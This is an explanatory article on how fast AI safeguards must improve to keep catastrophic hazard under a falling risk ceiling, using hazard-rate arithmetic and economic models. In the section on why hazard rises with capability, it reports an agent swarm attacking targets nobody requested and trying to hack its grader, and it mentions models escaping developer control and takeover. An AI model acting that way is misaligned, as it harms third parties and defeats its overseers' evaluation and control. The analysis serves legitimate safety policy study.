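# How fast AI safety must improve when catastrophic hazard grows with capability

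## Hazard rates, falling risk ceilings and the question of pace

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, safeguards that stop people from using the systems for attacks, and the security of the companies that build them. Much of the current debate is about pace. The most capable systems, called frontier systems, improve every few months, and a safeguard that was good enough for last year's system may be too weak for this year's. One way to make this worry precise is to set a limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe, lower it on a schedule, and ask how fast safeguards must improve to stay within it as the systems become more capable.

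Authors differ on what counts as a catastrophe, so a risk figure means little until one knows which event it refers to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research is, uses the word to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, whatever technology causes it. A cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would meet neither definition, though many people would call it catastrophic.

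### Adding up hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total hazard over a period. The probability of getting through the whole period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the later months' hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The two numbers are nearly equal when the cumulative hazard is small, but the gap grows as it rises, and a 75% probability of catastrophe requires a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

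A constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run. At 1% a year, the cumulative hazard reaches 1 after a century, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. After five centuries, the chance of survival is below 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-term survival is possible only if cumulative hazard is finite, which requires the hazard rate to eventually fall toward zero. Halting technology at a level that still carries some danger does not meet this condition.

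Any constant hazard makes catastrophe all but certain eventually, but how long that takes depends on the size of the hazard. The same paper cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 per year. Nobody alive needs to plan around a constant hazard of that size. At 1% a year, however, catastrophe becomes likely within a few generations.

A declining risk ceiling is a cap on the hazard rate that falls on a schedule, so that the hazard it allows over all future time adds up to a finite total. Suppose the ceiling starts at 1% a year and halves every 24 months. Its continuous rate of decline, d, is (ln 2) / 2, or 0.347 a year. The total hazard allowed is the starting ceiling divided by d, which is 0.01 / 0.347 = 0.0289, or about 2.9%. If hazard stays at the ceiling forever, the probability that the catastrophe ever happens is about 2.8%.

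| Years from the start | Falling ceiling, per year | Cumulative hazard under the falling ceiling | Cumulative hazard at a constant 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 10% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.9% | 100% |

Half of the total allowance falls in the first two years. The total is proportional to the halving time, so a ceiling that halved every four years would allow twice as much. The total is finite only if the ceiling keeps falling. If the ceiling fell from 1% and then settled at 0.1% a year, the total would grow without limit.

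### Why hazard may rise with capability

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a strong one it can do great damage before anyone intervenes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues this from an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from the rival company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but he thinks an equally misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over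 the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

Misuse by people is a second way for hazard to grow with capability. A terrorist gains nothing from a model that knows little biology but might gain a great deal from one that surpasses most biologists. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

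Those safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so the third route is theft or escape. A thief can run a copied model without the developer's monitoring, and a model that copied itself out of the developer's data centre would also run unmonitored. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, adds that stolen algorithms could let someone else build a dangerous system even if the company that discovered them never did. More capable models are more valuable to steal and presumably better at escaping unaided.

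Hazard may not rise with capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow it to rise or fall as technology advances, since one state of technology may include both the means to engineer pathogens and the means to detect them and vaccinate against them. Amodei likewise expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against other AI systems. The required rate of safety improvement depends on how fast the danger would grow with no safeguards, so it helps to distinguish that danger from the fraction of it that safeguards leave in place.

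### State hazard and step hazard

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity stays exposed to them, from step risks, which spike during or soon after a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to AI. Asteroid strikes are a state risk, while the creation of the first superintelligent system would be a step risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses both terms for ordinary progress at the frontier, where state hazard accrues with each month that a model of given capability is in the world and step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

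The distinction between state and step hazard affects whether slowing AI down reduces risk. In an invented example, each month of operation carries a state hazard of 0.002, and each new generation of models adds a step hazard of 0.01. Six generations in one year produce 0.024 of state hazard and 0.06 of step hazard, or 0.084 in total. Spreading the same six generations over two years doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, which raises the total to 0.108. Slowing down therefore reduces the total only if people learn enough about safety in the added months to lower both rates, in this example by more than about 22% on average. A pause prevents new step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues to accumulate.

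It is uncertain how much of the hazard is state hazard. In the reference scenario of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), state hazard makes up half of the cumulative hazard, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the second half of capability development. These proportions look more like modelling choices than measurements.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the point about state hazard to argue for speed. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level, which lowers cumulative hazard (provided it was finite to begin with). They also give a case where the argument fails, in which hazard is the product of a technology level and a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)², regardless of technology. If the technology level grows as (1 + t) to a power below 1, total hazard is finite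 and long-term survival is possible. If the power is above 1, total hazard is infinite. Exponential growth in technology would far outpace such a safety factor. So whether speed is dangerous depends largely on whether safety improves with technology or only with the passage of time.

### A ceiling of 1% a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, lists four ways the US government could slow the frontier: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for safety research, a limit on which models may help with AI research, and a risk ceiling. The group called the risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal regime. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk that each company's operations will create over a specified future period, and the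 government would average their estimates with fixed weights. The post gives the example of a rule requiring companies to incur less than 1% existential risk per month.

The group bases the 1% on several judgments, which it offers as an example, and says it is highly uncertain. It assumes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that a takeoff this fast would carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the risk cap in force, it estimates that the chance might fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. It also assumes that three frontier companies share the risk.

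A 40% probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread over three companies and 18 months, this comes to 0.95% per company per month, close to the 1% figure. The same calculation for the full-speed case gives 2.6%. But the regime is meant to slow the takeoff, and the group thinks that domestic slowing could add at most a year or so. If the takeoff lasted 30 months instead of 18, a 40% total would allow each company only about 0.6% a month. The 1% figure is also an average. The group would set the monthly maximum higher, because the early stages of a takeoff may be safer than the later ones.

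Three companies that each ran at 1% a month would together create a 30% chance of catastrophe within a year. The cap is also flat, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that the 75% total counts hazard only during the takeoff. This assumes the danger ends there, for example because a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If the danger continues, the hazard allowed by a flat cap adds up without limit, so the cap would have to fall over time.

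The AI Futures Project calls its threshold of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per aircraft flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14 in a million per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation figure, and the failure is the permanent disempowerment of humanity and possibly its extinction. The units differ, since many aircraft fly at once and a frontier company is a single operation, but no plausible adjustment would bring the two standards close together. The group still thinks that even 1% might be extremely hard to meet when the technology changes so quickly.

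A risk ceiling would also be hard to check. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 about 98 statements on such limits. Participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. By November 2026, writers on the AI Futures Project's own blog had moved away from such caps for the time being. Westover argued there that, without a mature science of risk assessment, safety arguments would give dangerous development "a stamp of approval". In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, a share that an auditor can measure. A risk ceiling may still serve as a yardstick, even if no regulator can yet enforce one.

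### The dispute about pace

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave a pessimistic view in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, on the day the report's second edition came out in February 2026. He said that the pace of advances is "still much greater" than the pace of progress in managing and mitigating the risks, but gave no figure for either. He used hacking as an example. In late 2025 a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks, and he thought the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use. Asked whether researchers would solve alignment before AI becomes transformative, he said he did not know.

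In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from it. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his November sequel he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejected a complete halt.

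Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that keeping risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even accounting for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that their proposal would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year, which they expect to be too little to prevent a takeover.

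The AI Futures Project's August figures give a rough idea of how far apart the two positions are. Going from a 75% chance of takeover to 40% cuts cumulative hazard by a factor of 2.7. If one added year accounted for that whole reduction, hazard would halve with about every eight months of extra time. This overstates the effect of time alone, since the proposed regime would also push companies toward safer designs. At that rate, it would take almost four added years to get from 75% down to the 2.8% allowed by the falling ceiling worked out above. Amodei's year or two would be enough if safety research today is two or three times as productive as those figures imply, while Lifland's many years would be needed if each further halving is harder than the last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

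## The rate at which safeguards must improve

A short calculation shows how fast safeguards must improve to keep the hazard rate under a falling ceiling while AI systems become more capable.

### The accounting identity

Let C be capability on some stated scale, and let N be exposure, meaning the number of running systems, users or tasks. Unprotected hazard is the hazard rate that would exist with no safeguards in place. Suppose that it is proportional to exposure and that it rises by e percent when capability rises by one percent. The number e is the hazard elasticity. If safeguards leave a residual share q of the unprotected hazard, the actual hazard rate is

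h = k × N × C^e × q

where k is a constant that sets the units. Say that capability doubles, exposure rises by half, e is 1, and better safeguards cut the residual share from 10% to 5%. Hazard changes by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. The safeguards are twice as good as before, and the danger has still risen by 50%.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If capability grows at rate g, exposure grows at rate n, and the residual share falls at rate s, then hazard grows at e·g + n − s. A hazard that starts at the ceiling stays under it only if it falls at least as fast as the ceiling does, at rate d. The required rate of safety improvement is therefore

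s ≥ e·g + n + d

Safeguards must improve fast enough to offset the growth in danger from rising capability (e·g) and wider use (n), and to reduce the hazard at the scheduled rate (d).

Economic models of catastrophic risk contain this identity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is technology and a lower x means society gives up more consumption for safety. The growth rate of hazard is then α times the growth rate of A plus β times the growth rate of x, so α is the elasticity and x^β corresponds to the residual share. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the residual share is e^(−S), where S is a stock of safety knowledge, so adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard.

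The stock of safety knowledge can also shrink. In one variant of that model, half of it loses its value over the whole rise in capability, because methods that worked on weak models stop working on strong ones. A lab that had halved the residual share four times, to 1/16, would keep only two of those halvings, leaving a residual share of 1/4. So s is a net rate, and some safety work only replaces lost protection.

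None of this is evidence that safety is falling behind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) derive a similar inequality, in which the gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They call such results "mathematical consequences of the representation" and say that only measurements could show that capability is outpacing control.

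### Risk per unit of capability

Risk per unit of capability, h/C, is analogous to the deaths per passenger-mile that engineers track. If hazard falls at rate d while capability grows at rate g, this ratio falls at rate g + d. Because this follows from arithmetic alone, the fall does not show how much safeguards contributed.

The ratio of risk to capability falls at the rate safeguards must improve when e = 1 and n = 0, and otherwise only by coincidence. If capability doubles every 4 months and hazard halves every 24 months, the ratio halves every 3.4 months. If capability has no effect on danger (e = 0), safeguards need to halve the residual share only every 24 months, and almost all of the ratio's fall comes from dividing by growing capability. If e = 2, safeguards must halve the residual share every 1.8 months, about twice as fast as the ratio falls.

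### Halving times and the base case

Rates are easier to compare as halving and doubling times. A quantity that grows or shrinks at a continuous rate r doubles or halves in a time of (ln 2)/r, so the condition becomes, with constant exposure,

1/T(safety) = e/T(capability doubling) + 1/T(ceiling halving)

Growing exposure adds a further term, 1/T(exposure doubling).

In the base case, capability doubles every 4 months, e is 1, exposure is constant, and the ceiling halves every 24 months. The residual share must then halve 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24 times a month, or about once every 3.4 months. That is 3.5 halvings a year, which cuts the share about 11-fold.

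| Case | Capability doubles every | e | Ceiling halves every | Residual share must halve every | Cut needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 4 months | 1 | 24 months | 3.4 months | 11-fold |
| Slower capability growth | 7 months | 1 | 24 months | 5.4 months | 4.6-fold |
| Danger less sensitive to capability | 4 months | 0.5 | 24 months | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Slower growth and less sensitive danger | 7 months | 0.5 | 24 months | 8.8 months | 2.6-fold |
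| Danger more sensitive to capability | 4 months | 2 | 24 months | 1.8 months | 91-fold |
| Base case, exposure doubling yearly | 4 months | 1 | 24 months | 2.7 months | 23-fold |
| Base case, steeper ceiling | 4 months | 1 | 12 months | 3 months | 16-fold |
| Base case, flat ceiling | 4 months | 1 | never | 4 months | 8-fold |

The ceiling's schedule has a fairly small effect on the required rate of improvement. In the base case, six sevenths of the required improvement offsets the growth in danger, and only one seventh lowers the hazard. Replacing the falling ceiling with a flat one would relax the requirement from 3.4 months to 4. Halving the elasticity while keeping the falling ceiling would relax it to 6.

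The requirement also compounds. After two years of the base case, unprotected hazard is 64 times its starting level and the ceiling has halved, so the residual share must fall to 1/128 of its starting value. A safeguard that let through one dangerous attempt in 100 at the start would have to let through no more than one in 12,800 after two years, and about one in 1.6 million after four.

### Why the capability scale cancels out

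There is no agreed unit of capability, but the required rate does not depend on which unit is used. Suppose one analyst measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which doubles every 4 months. A second analyst uses the square of that length, which doubles every 2 months. If unprotected hazard is proportional to task length, the elasticity is 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second, because the squared length doubles twice each time hazard doubles. The product e·g is therefore the same on both scales, and both analysts find a required halving time of 3.4 months.

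Capability affects the required rate only through the growth of unprotected hazard. If researchers could measure that growth directly, they would not need capability in the calculation, and the condition would be 1/T(safety) = 1/T(unprotected hazard doubling) + 1/T(ceiling halving). They use capability because they can measure it, while nobody can observe what frontier systems would do without safeguards. The capability doubling time and the elasticity must therefore use the same capability scale. An analyst who combined the 2-month doubling time from one study with the elasticity of 1 from another, which uses a different scale, would get 1.8 months, a requirement almost twice as strict as the true one.

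Other ways of comparing capability with safety do depend on the scale. Sienicki and Sienicki define their gap as capability minus control, and they note that different scales and weights would change both its size and how fast it appears to grow. Risk per unit of capability has the same weakness, since its halving time in the base case drops from 3.4 months to 1.8 months if capability is replaced by its square.

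### Constant hazard, finite totals and the ceiling

Staying under the falling ceiling is the strictest of three conditions that are easily confused. Keeping hazard constant requires s = e·g + n, which is a halving time of 4 months in the base case. This also satisfies a flat cap, such as the AI Futures Project's 1% a month, if hazard starts at or below the cap. Keeping cumulative hazard finite requires s to exceed e·g + n by a fixed margin, however small. The cumulative hazard over all time is then the starting hazard divided by that margin. Staying under the ceiling sets a minimum size for the margin.

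With a starting hazard of 1% a year and the base case's growth in danger, the results are as follows.

| Residual share halves every | Hazard rate | Cumulative hazard over all time | Probability that catastrophe ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | doubles every 3 years | unlimited | 100% |
| 4.0 months | stays at 1% a year | unlimited | 100% |
| 3.9 months | halves every 13 years | 0.188 | 17% |
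| 3.7 months | halves every 4.1 years | 0.059 | 5.8% |
| 3.4 months | halves every 2 years | 0.029 | 2.8% |
| 3.0 months | halves every year | 0.014 | 1.4% |

Catastrophe is eventually certain with a halving time of 4.0 months, but its probability is 2.8% with a halving time of 3.4 months. Measurements of safety trends are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these cases. The difference is much smaller over a few years. Cumulative hazard in the first four years is 4% with a halving time of 4.0 months, 3.6% with 3.9 months, and 2.2% under the ceiling.

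The finite-total condition also allows hazard to fall at a slowing rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if hazard falls as a power of time, 1/t^κ, the total is finite only when κ is greater than 1. A hazard of 1% a year that fell as 1/(1 + t)², with t in years, would add up to 1% over all time. If it fell as 1/(1 + t), the total would be infinite, so eventual catastrophe would be mathematically certain. But the cumulative hazard would take about e^100 years to reach 1, far longer than the age of the universe. We can learn little about risk over the next century from whether the total is finite, which is a good reason to use a numerical ceiling.

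### How long headroom lasts

So far hazard has started exactly at the ceiling. If it starts lower, safeguards can improve too slowly for a while without breaching it. Let R be the ceiling divided by the actual hazard at the start. The gap closes at the required rate minus the achieved rate, so the headroom lasts for

t = ln R / (e·g + n + d − s)

In the base case, if hazard starts at a tenth of the ceiling and safeguards don't improve, it reaches the ceiling in 11 months. This takes 16 months if the residual share halves every 12 months, and 27 months if it halves every 6 months. Because hazard grows exponentially, starting at a hundredth of the ceiling instead of a tenth only doubles these times.

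Sienicki and Sienicki note that a widening gap between capability and control may stay within an acceptable margin for some time. During that time, a company can truthfully report that it is under the ceiling even though its safeguards improve too slowly every month. Compliance today is therefore weak evidence that safeguards are improving fast enough unless R is also known, and estimates of R are at least as uncertain as estimates of the hazard.

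The formula also assumes steady growth. If growth speeds up, the headroom runs out more abruptly. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which rests on judgments rather than measurements, hazard under full-speed development starts at 0.0047 a month, about a tenth of a flat ceiling of 0.0492, and passes the ceiling after 13.1 months. Hazard doubles about every 4 months on average until then, but about every month afterwards, because AI systems are speeding up AI research. When development ends at month 18, hazard is 24 times the ceiling. A regulator who extrapolated from the first year would have expected it to be only slightly more than twice the ceiling.

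### If hazard levels off

The assumption of constant elasticity may fail at high capability. One can think of hazard as the number of dangerous attempts per year times the chance that each succeeds. Capability may raise that chance steeply at first, but it cannot go above 1. Once it reaches 1, unprotected hazard grows only with the number of attempts.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and human extinction after an AI takeover, starts with hazard that rises as a power of consumption, as in the identity above, and then gives two alternatives in which hazard grows more slowly. In one, hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth adds a fixed amount of hazard each year. In the other, hazard approaches an upper bound. The same formulas can be used with capability in place of consumption. If unprotected hazard starts near zero and rises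 by equal amounts each year, its percentage growth keeps slowing, and the required halving time under the 24-month ceiling lengthens to 9.8 months after two years and 13.9 months after four. If hazard has an upper bound, the required halving time eventually approaches 24 months, the time the ceiling itself takes to halve.

The chance of catastrophe then depends heavily on when unprotected hazard stops growing. Suppose hazard starts at 1% a year, the residual share halves every 6 months, and unprotected hazard doubles every 4 months for two years before levelling off. Actual hazard rises to 4% a year, eight times the ceiling at that date, then falls back to the ceiling by the end of year four. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.072, which gives a 7% chance of catastrophe instead of the 2.8% that the ceiling allows. If unprotected hazard levels off after four years, actual hazard peaks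 at 16% a year and the chance of catastrophe is 28%.

If capability plateaus, safeguards must halve the hazard a fixed number of times by a certain date, rather than improve at a permanent rate. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability has an endpoint, and the hazard of operating the final model without safeguards is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore deliver 5.8 halvings before that model arrives. That is one halving every 3.1 months in the full-speed scenario of 18 months, or one every 5.2 months with an extra year of delay. Once the final model exists, safeguards need no further improvement to meet the flat ceiling, though cumulative hazard keeps growing.

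### The fastest permissible growth in capability

The condition can also be solved for capability. If safeguards improve at a known rate, the fastest growth that keeps hazard under the ceiling is

g ≤ (s − n − d)/e

Suppose that the residual share halves every 12 months, exposure is constant, and e is 1. Then 1/12 − 1/24 = 1/24, so capability may double at most once every 24 months. With e = 2 the limit is once every 48 months, and with e = 0.5 it is once every 12 months. If exposure also doubles every 24 months, capability may not grow at all.

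*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the computing power used for it, so halving that computing power slows research by only 29%. If the growth rate of capability followed the same relation, lengthening its doubling time from 4 months to 24, a sixfold slowdown, would require a 36-fold cut in computing power. A company that devoted half of its computing power to capability research would have to reduce that share to 1.4%, and reduce it further as its total computing power grew.

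A limit calculated this way counts only state hazard. Including step hazard, the danger of each advance, makes the limit tighter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include step hazard by multiplying hazard by the speed of technological advance raised to a power ζ. Under steady exponential growth, the speed of advance is proportional to the level already reached, so the effective elasticity rises from α to α + ζ. If α and ζ are both 1, the effective elasticity is 2, and the 24-month limit becomes 48 months. Slowing down would also bring an immediate one-off drop in hazard.

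Better AI may also improve safeguards, which would loosen the limit. Suppose that each 1% rise in capability cuts the residual share by b percent, on top of whatever safety work achieves independently. The denominator in the formula then becomes e − b. With e = 1 and b = 0.5, the limit in the example relaxes from 24 months to 12. If b is greater than e, faster progress lowers hazard and there is no upper limit. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". The case for a speed limit therefore depends on an empirical question, whether AI helps defence more than it adds to danger.

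The limit should change as estimates of these quantities change. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a formal argument for an adjustable limit. In their model, a firm and a regulator learn about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, and scaling up is irreversible. The firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. A cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, revised as information arrives, gives society the best guaranteed outcome, however the firm might learn and whichever preferences it has among those the model allows. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never want to abandon partway through. The argument supports using an adjustable cap but does not determine how tight the cap should be.

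### Why the slowest-improving route dominates

A single residual share combines several possible routes to catastrophe, such as misuse, misalignment and the theft of a model, whose hazards add up. Suppose three routes are equally dangerous at the start. Hazard halves every year on two of them and doubles every two years on the third. After four years, the first two have each fallen to 1/16 of their starting level and the third has risen fourfold. Total hazard is then (1/16 + 1/16 + 4)/3, or about 1.4 times what it was, and the third route accounts for 97% of it.

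Total hazard in this example falls by about 21% in the first 16 months and takes almost three years to return to its starting level, so someone who looked only at the first year would see steady progress. Averaging the three trends would be even more misleading. Hazard halves every year on two of the routes and doubles every two years on the third, which averages to one halving every two years, exactly the pace of the 24-month ceiling. The average therefore puts hazard after four years right at the ceiling, when it would actually be 5.5 times as high. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that an aggregate score can hide inadequate protection in one critical channel behind improvements elsewhere.

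Even a minor route can matter if it keeps growing. If the third route started at 1% of the hazard and the rest halved every year, the total would stay under the falling ceiling for about six and a half years, and then the third route alone would exceed it.

If an attacker has to get past two independent safeguards on the same route, the safeguards' residual shares multiply, so their rates of improvement add. Two safeguards that each halve their residual share every 12 months together halve the combined share every 6 months. This benefit disappears if one method defeats both. A company can make up for a slowly improving safeguard with a faster one on the same route, but it cannot make up for a neglected route by improving another.

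### Converting a measured trend into a halving time

Any two measurements of the same quantity, taken a time t apart, give a halving time:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(before/after)

If 40% of attacks on a safeguard succeed at first and 5% succeed 18 months later, the success rate has fallen eightfold, which is three halvings, or one every 6 months. A negative halving time means that the success rate has grown, and the absolute value of that number is the doubling time.

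The halving time must be compared with the right benchmark, which depends on what the researchers measured.

| Measured quantity | Must fall at rate | Base case | Base case, exposure doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year | d | 24 months | 24 months |
| Hazard per user or task | n + d | 24 months | 8 months |
| Residual share | e·g + n + d | 3.4 months | 2.7 months |
| Hazard per unit of capability | g + d | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

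A halving time of 12 months would be twice as fast as necessary for the yearly hazard of catastrophe, but far too slow for the residual share.

The formula assumes that the two measurements are comparable. If attackers have become more skilled but the test still uses the old attacks, the measured decline overstates the real one. The formula also assumes a steady exponential trend, which two measurements cannot establish. A company that installs a new filter may cut successful attacks 20-fold overnight, which implies a halving time of a few hours. But the filter can only be installed once, so estimating a trend requires measurements across several generations of safeguards.

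A further assumption is that catastrophic hazard is proportional to the measured quantity. If a catastrophe requires two independent failures, each as likely as the measured one, hazard falls with the square of the measurement and halves in half the time. Hazard falls more slowly than the measurement when attackers can keep trying. An attacker who has 100 attempts and needs one success is almost certain to get through if each attempt has a 40% chance of success. After three halvings, to 5% per attempt, the attacker still has a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

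Halving times are also unreliable when they are based on small counts. A fall from eight serious incidents in one year to four in the next gives a halving time of 12 months, but random variation alone gives the underlying change a 95% range from a 6.6-fold fall to a 1.7-fold rise. When a later test finds no failures, the formula gives a meaningless halving time of zero, so the calculation should use an upper bound on the failure rate instead. For example, a test in which none of 300 attempts defeats the safeguard is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. If the rate a year earlier was 10%, the test supports a fall of at least tenfold, which means a halving time of 3.6 months or less.

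## Economic models of whether safety can keep up

Safeguards must improve at the rate e·g + n + d, but people may be unwilling to pay for such fast improvement, or unable to achieve it at any price. Economists have modelled both problems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a society that gives up more consumption for safety as it grows richer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan of Texas A&M University studies an AI company that must divide its computing power between safety and capability.

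### A society that buys safety as it grows richer

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology, A, sets the most that a society could consume. The society consumes a fraction x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning risky production processes or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate, as in the previous section, is

h = k × A^α × x^β

Here α is the hazard elasticity, and cutting x by 1% lowers hazard by about β percent. Since consumption is C = A × x, the same equation in terms of consumption is

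h = k × C^β / A^(β − α)

Suppose the society keeps consumption at today's level and spends all further growth on safety. If β is greater than α, hazard falls as technology advances. If β is less than or equal to α, hazard cannot fall unless consumption does, and long-run survival would require consumption to shrink toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They therefore assume that β exceeds α. They also assume that β exceeds 1, so that each further sacrifice of consumption adds less safety than the one before.

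This makes safety affordable, but the society must also want it enough. That depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ, or 2.8 if γ is 1.5. Once a planner has begun to buy safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1 − γ) = β × h × V

where V is the value of civilisation's future. The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra hazard that comes with it.

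If γ is above 1, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption (C) grows, so the value of the future levels off too. Hazard must fall in proportion to C^(1 − γ). With γ at 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is exactly 1, hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, and its total over time is infinite. If γ is below 1, the future keeps getting more valuable, but so does extra consumption, and hazard settles at a constant level. With γ at 0.9 and the paper's illustrative values for the other parameters, that level is 0.1% a year. Long-term survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that it is.

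In a poor society, the sacrifice that safety requires isn't yet worthwhile, so the planner sets x to 1 and hazard rises with technology. Later the sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and hazard peaks and declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use to describe how pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. The result holds at any discount rate, so it doesn't require the planner to care much about distant generations. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same "pivot to safety" as a result of fairly standard economic assumptions.

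Along this curve, the society spends nothing on safety until the day hazard peaks, which looks unrealistic. If the first safety measures were very cheap for the protection they gave, spending would start earlier, while hazard was still rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that this change would not affect the long-run decline in hazard.

### A decline of 0.4% a year

The December 2024 version of the paper illustrates the model with technology growing at 2% a year, α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%. The simulation can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now at just under 0.2%. Its long-run growth rate is

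−(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g = −(1 × 0.5 / 2.5) × 2% = −0.4% a year

The fraction x falls by 1.2% a year, so the residual share, x², falls by 2.4% a year and halves every 29 years. Danger from new technology offsets 2 points of that decline, so hazard falls by only 0.4% a year and takes about 173 years to halve. Consumption still grows, at 0.8% a year.

The probability of surviving from today onward is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. Only about 0.035 of that comes before the peak, and the rest accumulates over the centuries of slow decline afterwards. A ceiling that started at the same 0.1% a year and halved every 24 months would allow a total of 0.3%. Both totals are finite, but the ceiling falls 87 times as fast as the hazard declines. A proof that cumulative hazard is finite is therefore no evidence that society could meet a practical ceiling.

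Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the growth rate, the discount rate and γ from the economics literature, and set today's hazard to match a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. They chose α and β partly to make the rise and fall easy to see in a graph, so the 65% is not a forecast.

With these parameters, hazard takes five times as long to halve as technology takes to double. If technology doubled every 10 years instead of every 35, hazard would halve every 50 years. For hazard to halve every 24 months, technology would have to double every 4.8 months. AI capability grows about that fast by some measures. But technology in this model means the amount society could consume, which would have to rise more than fivefold each year.

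This relationship is also why Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally favour faster growth. In their example, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Growth can also be too slow for survival to be possible. With these parameters, if technology grew as a power of time, t^k, survival would be possible only if k were above 5.

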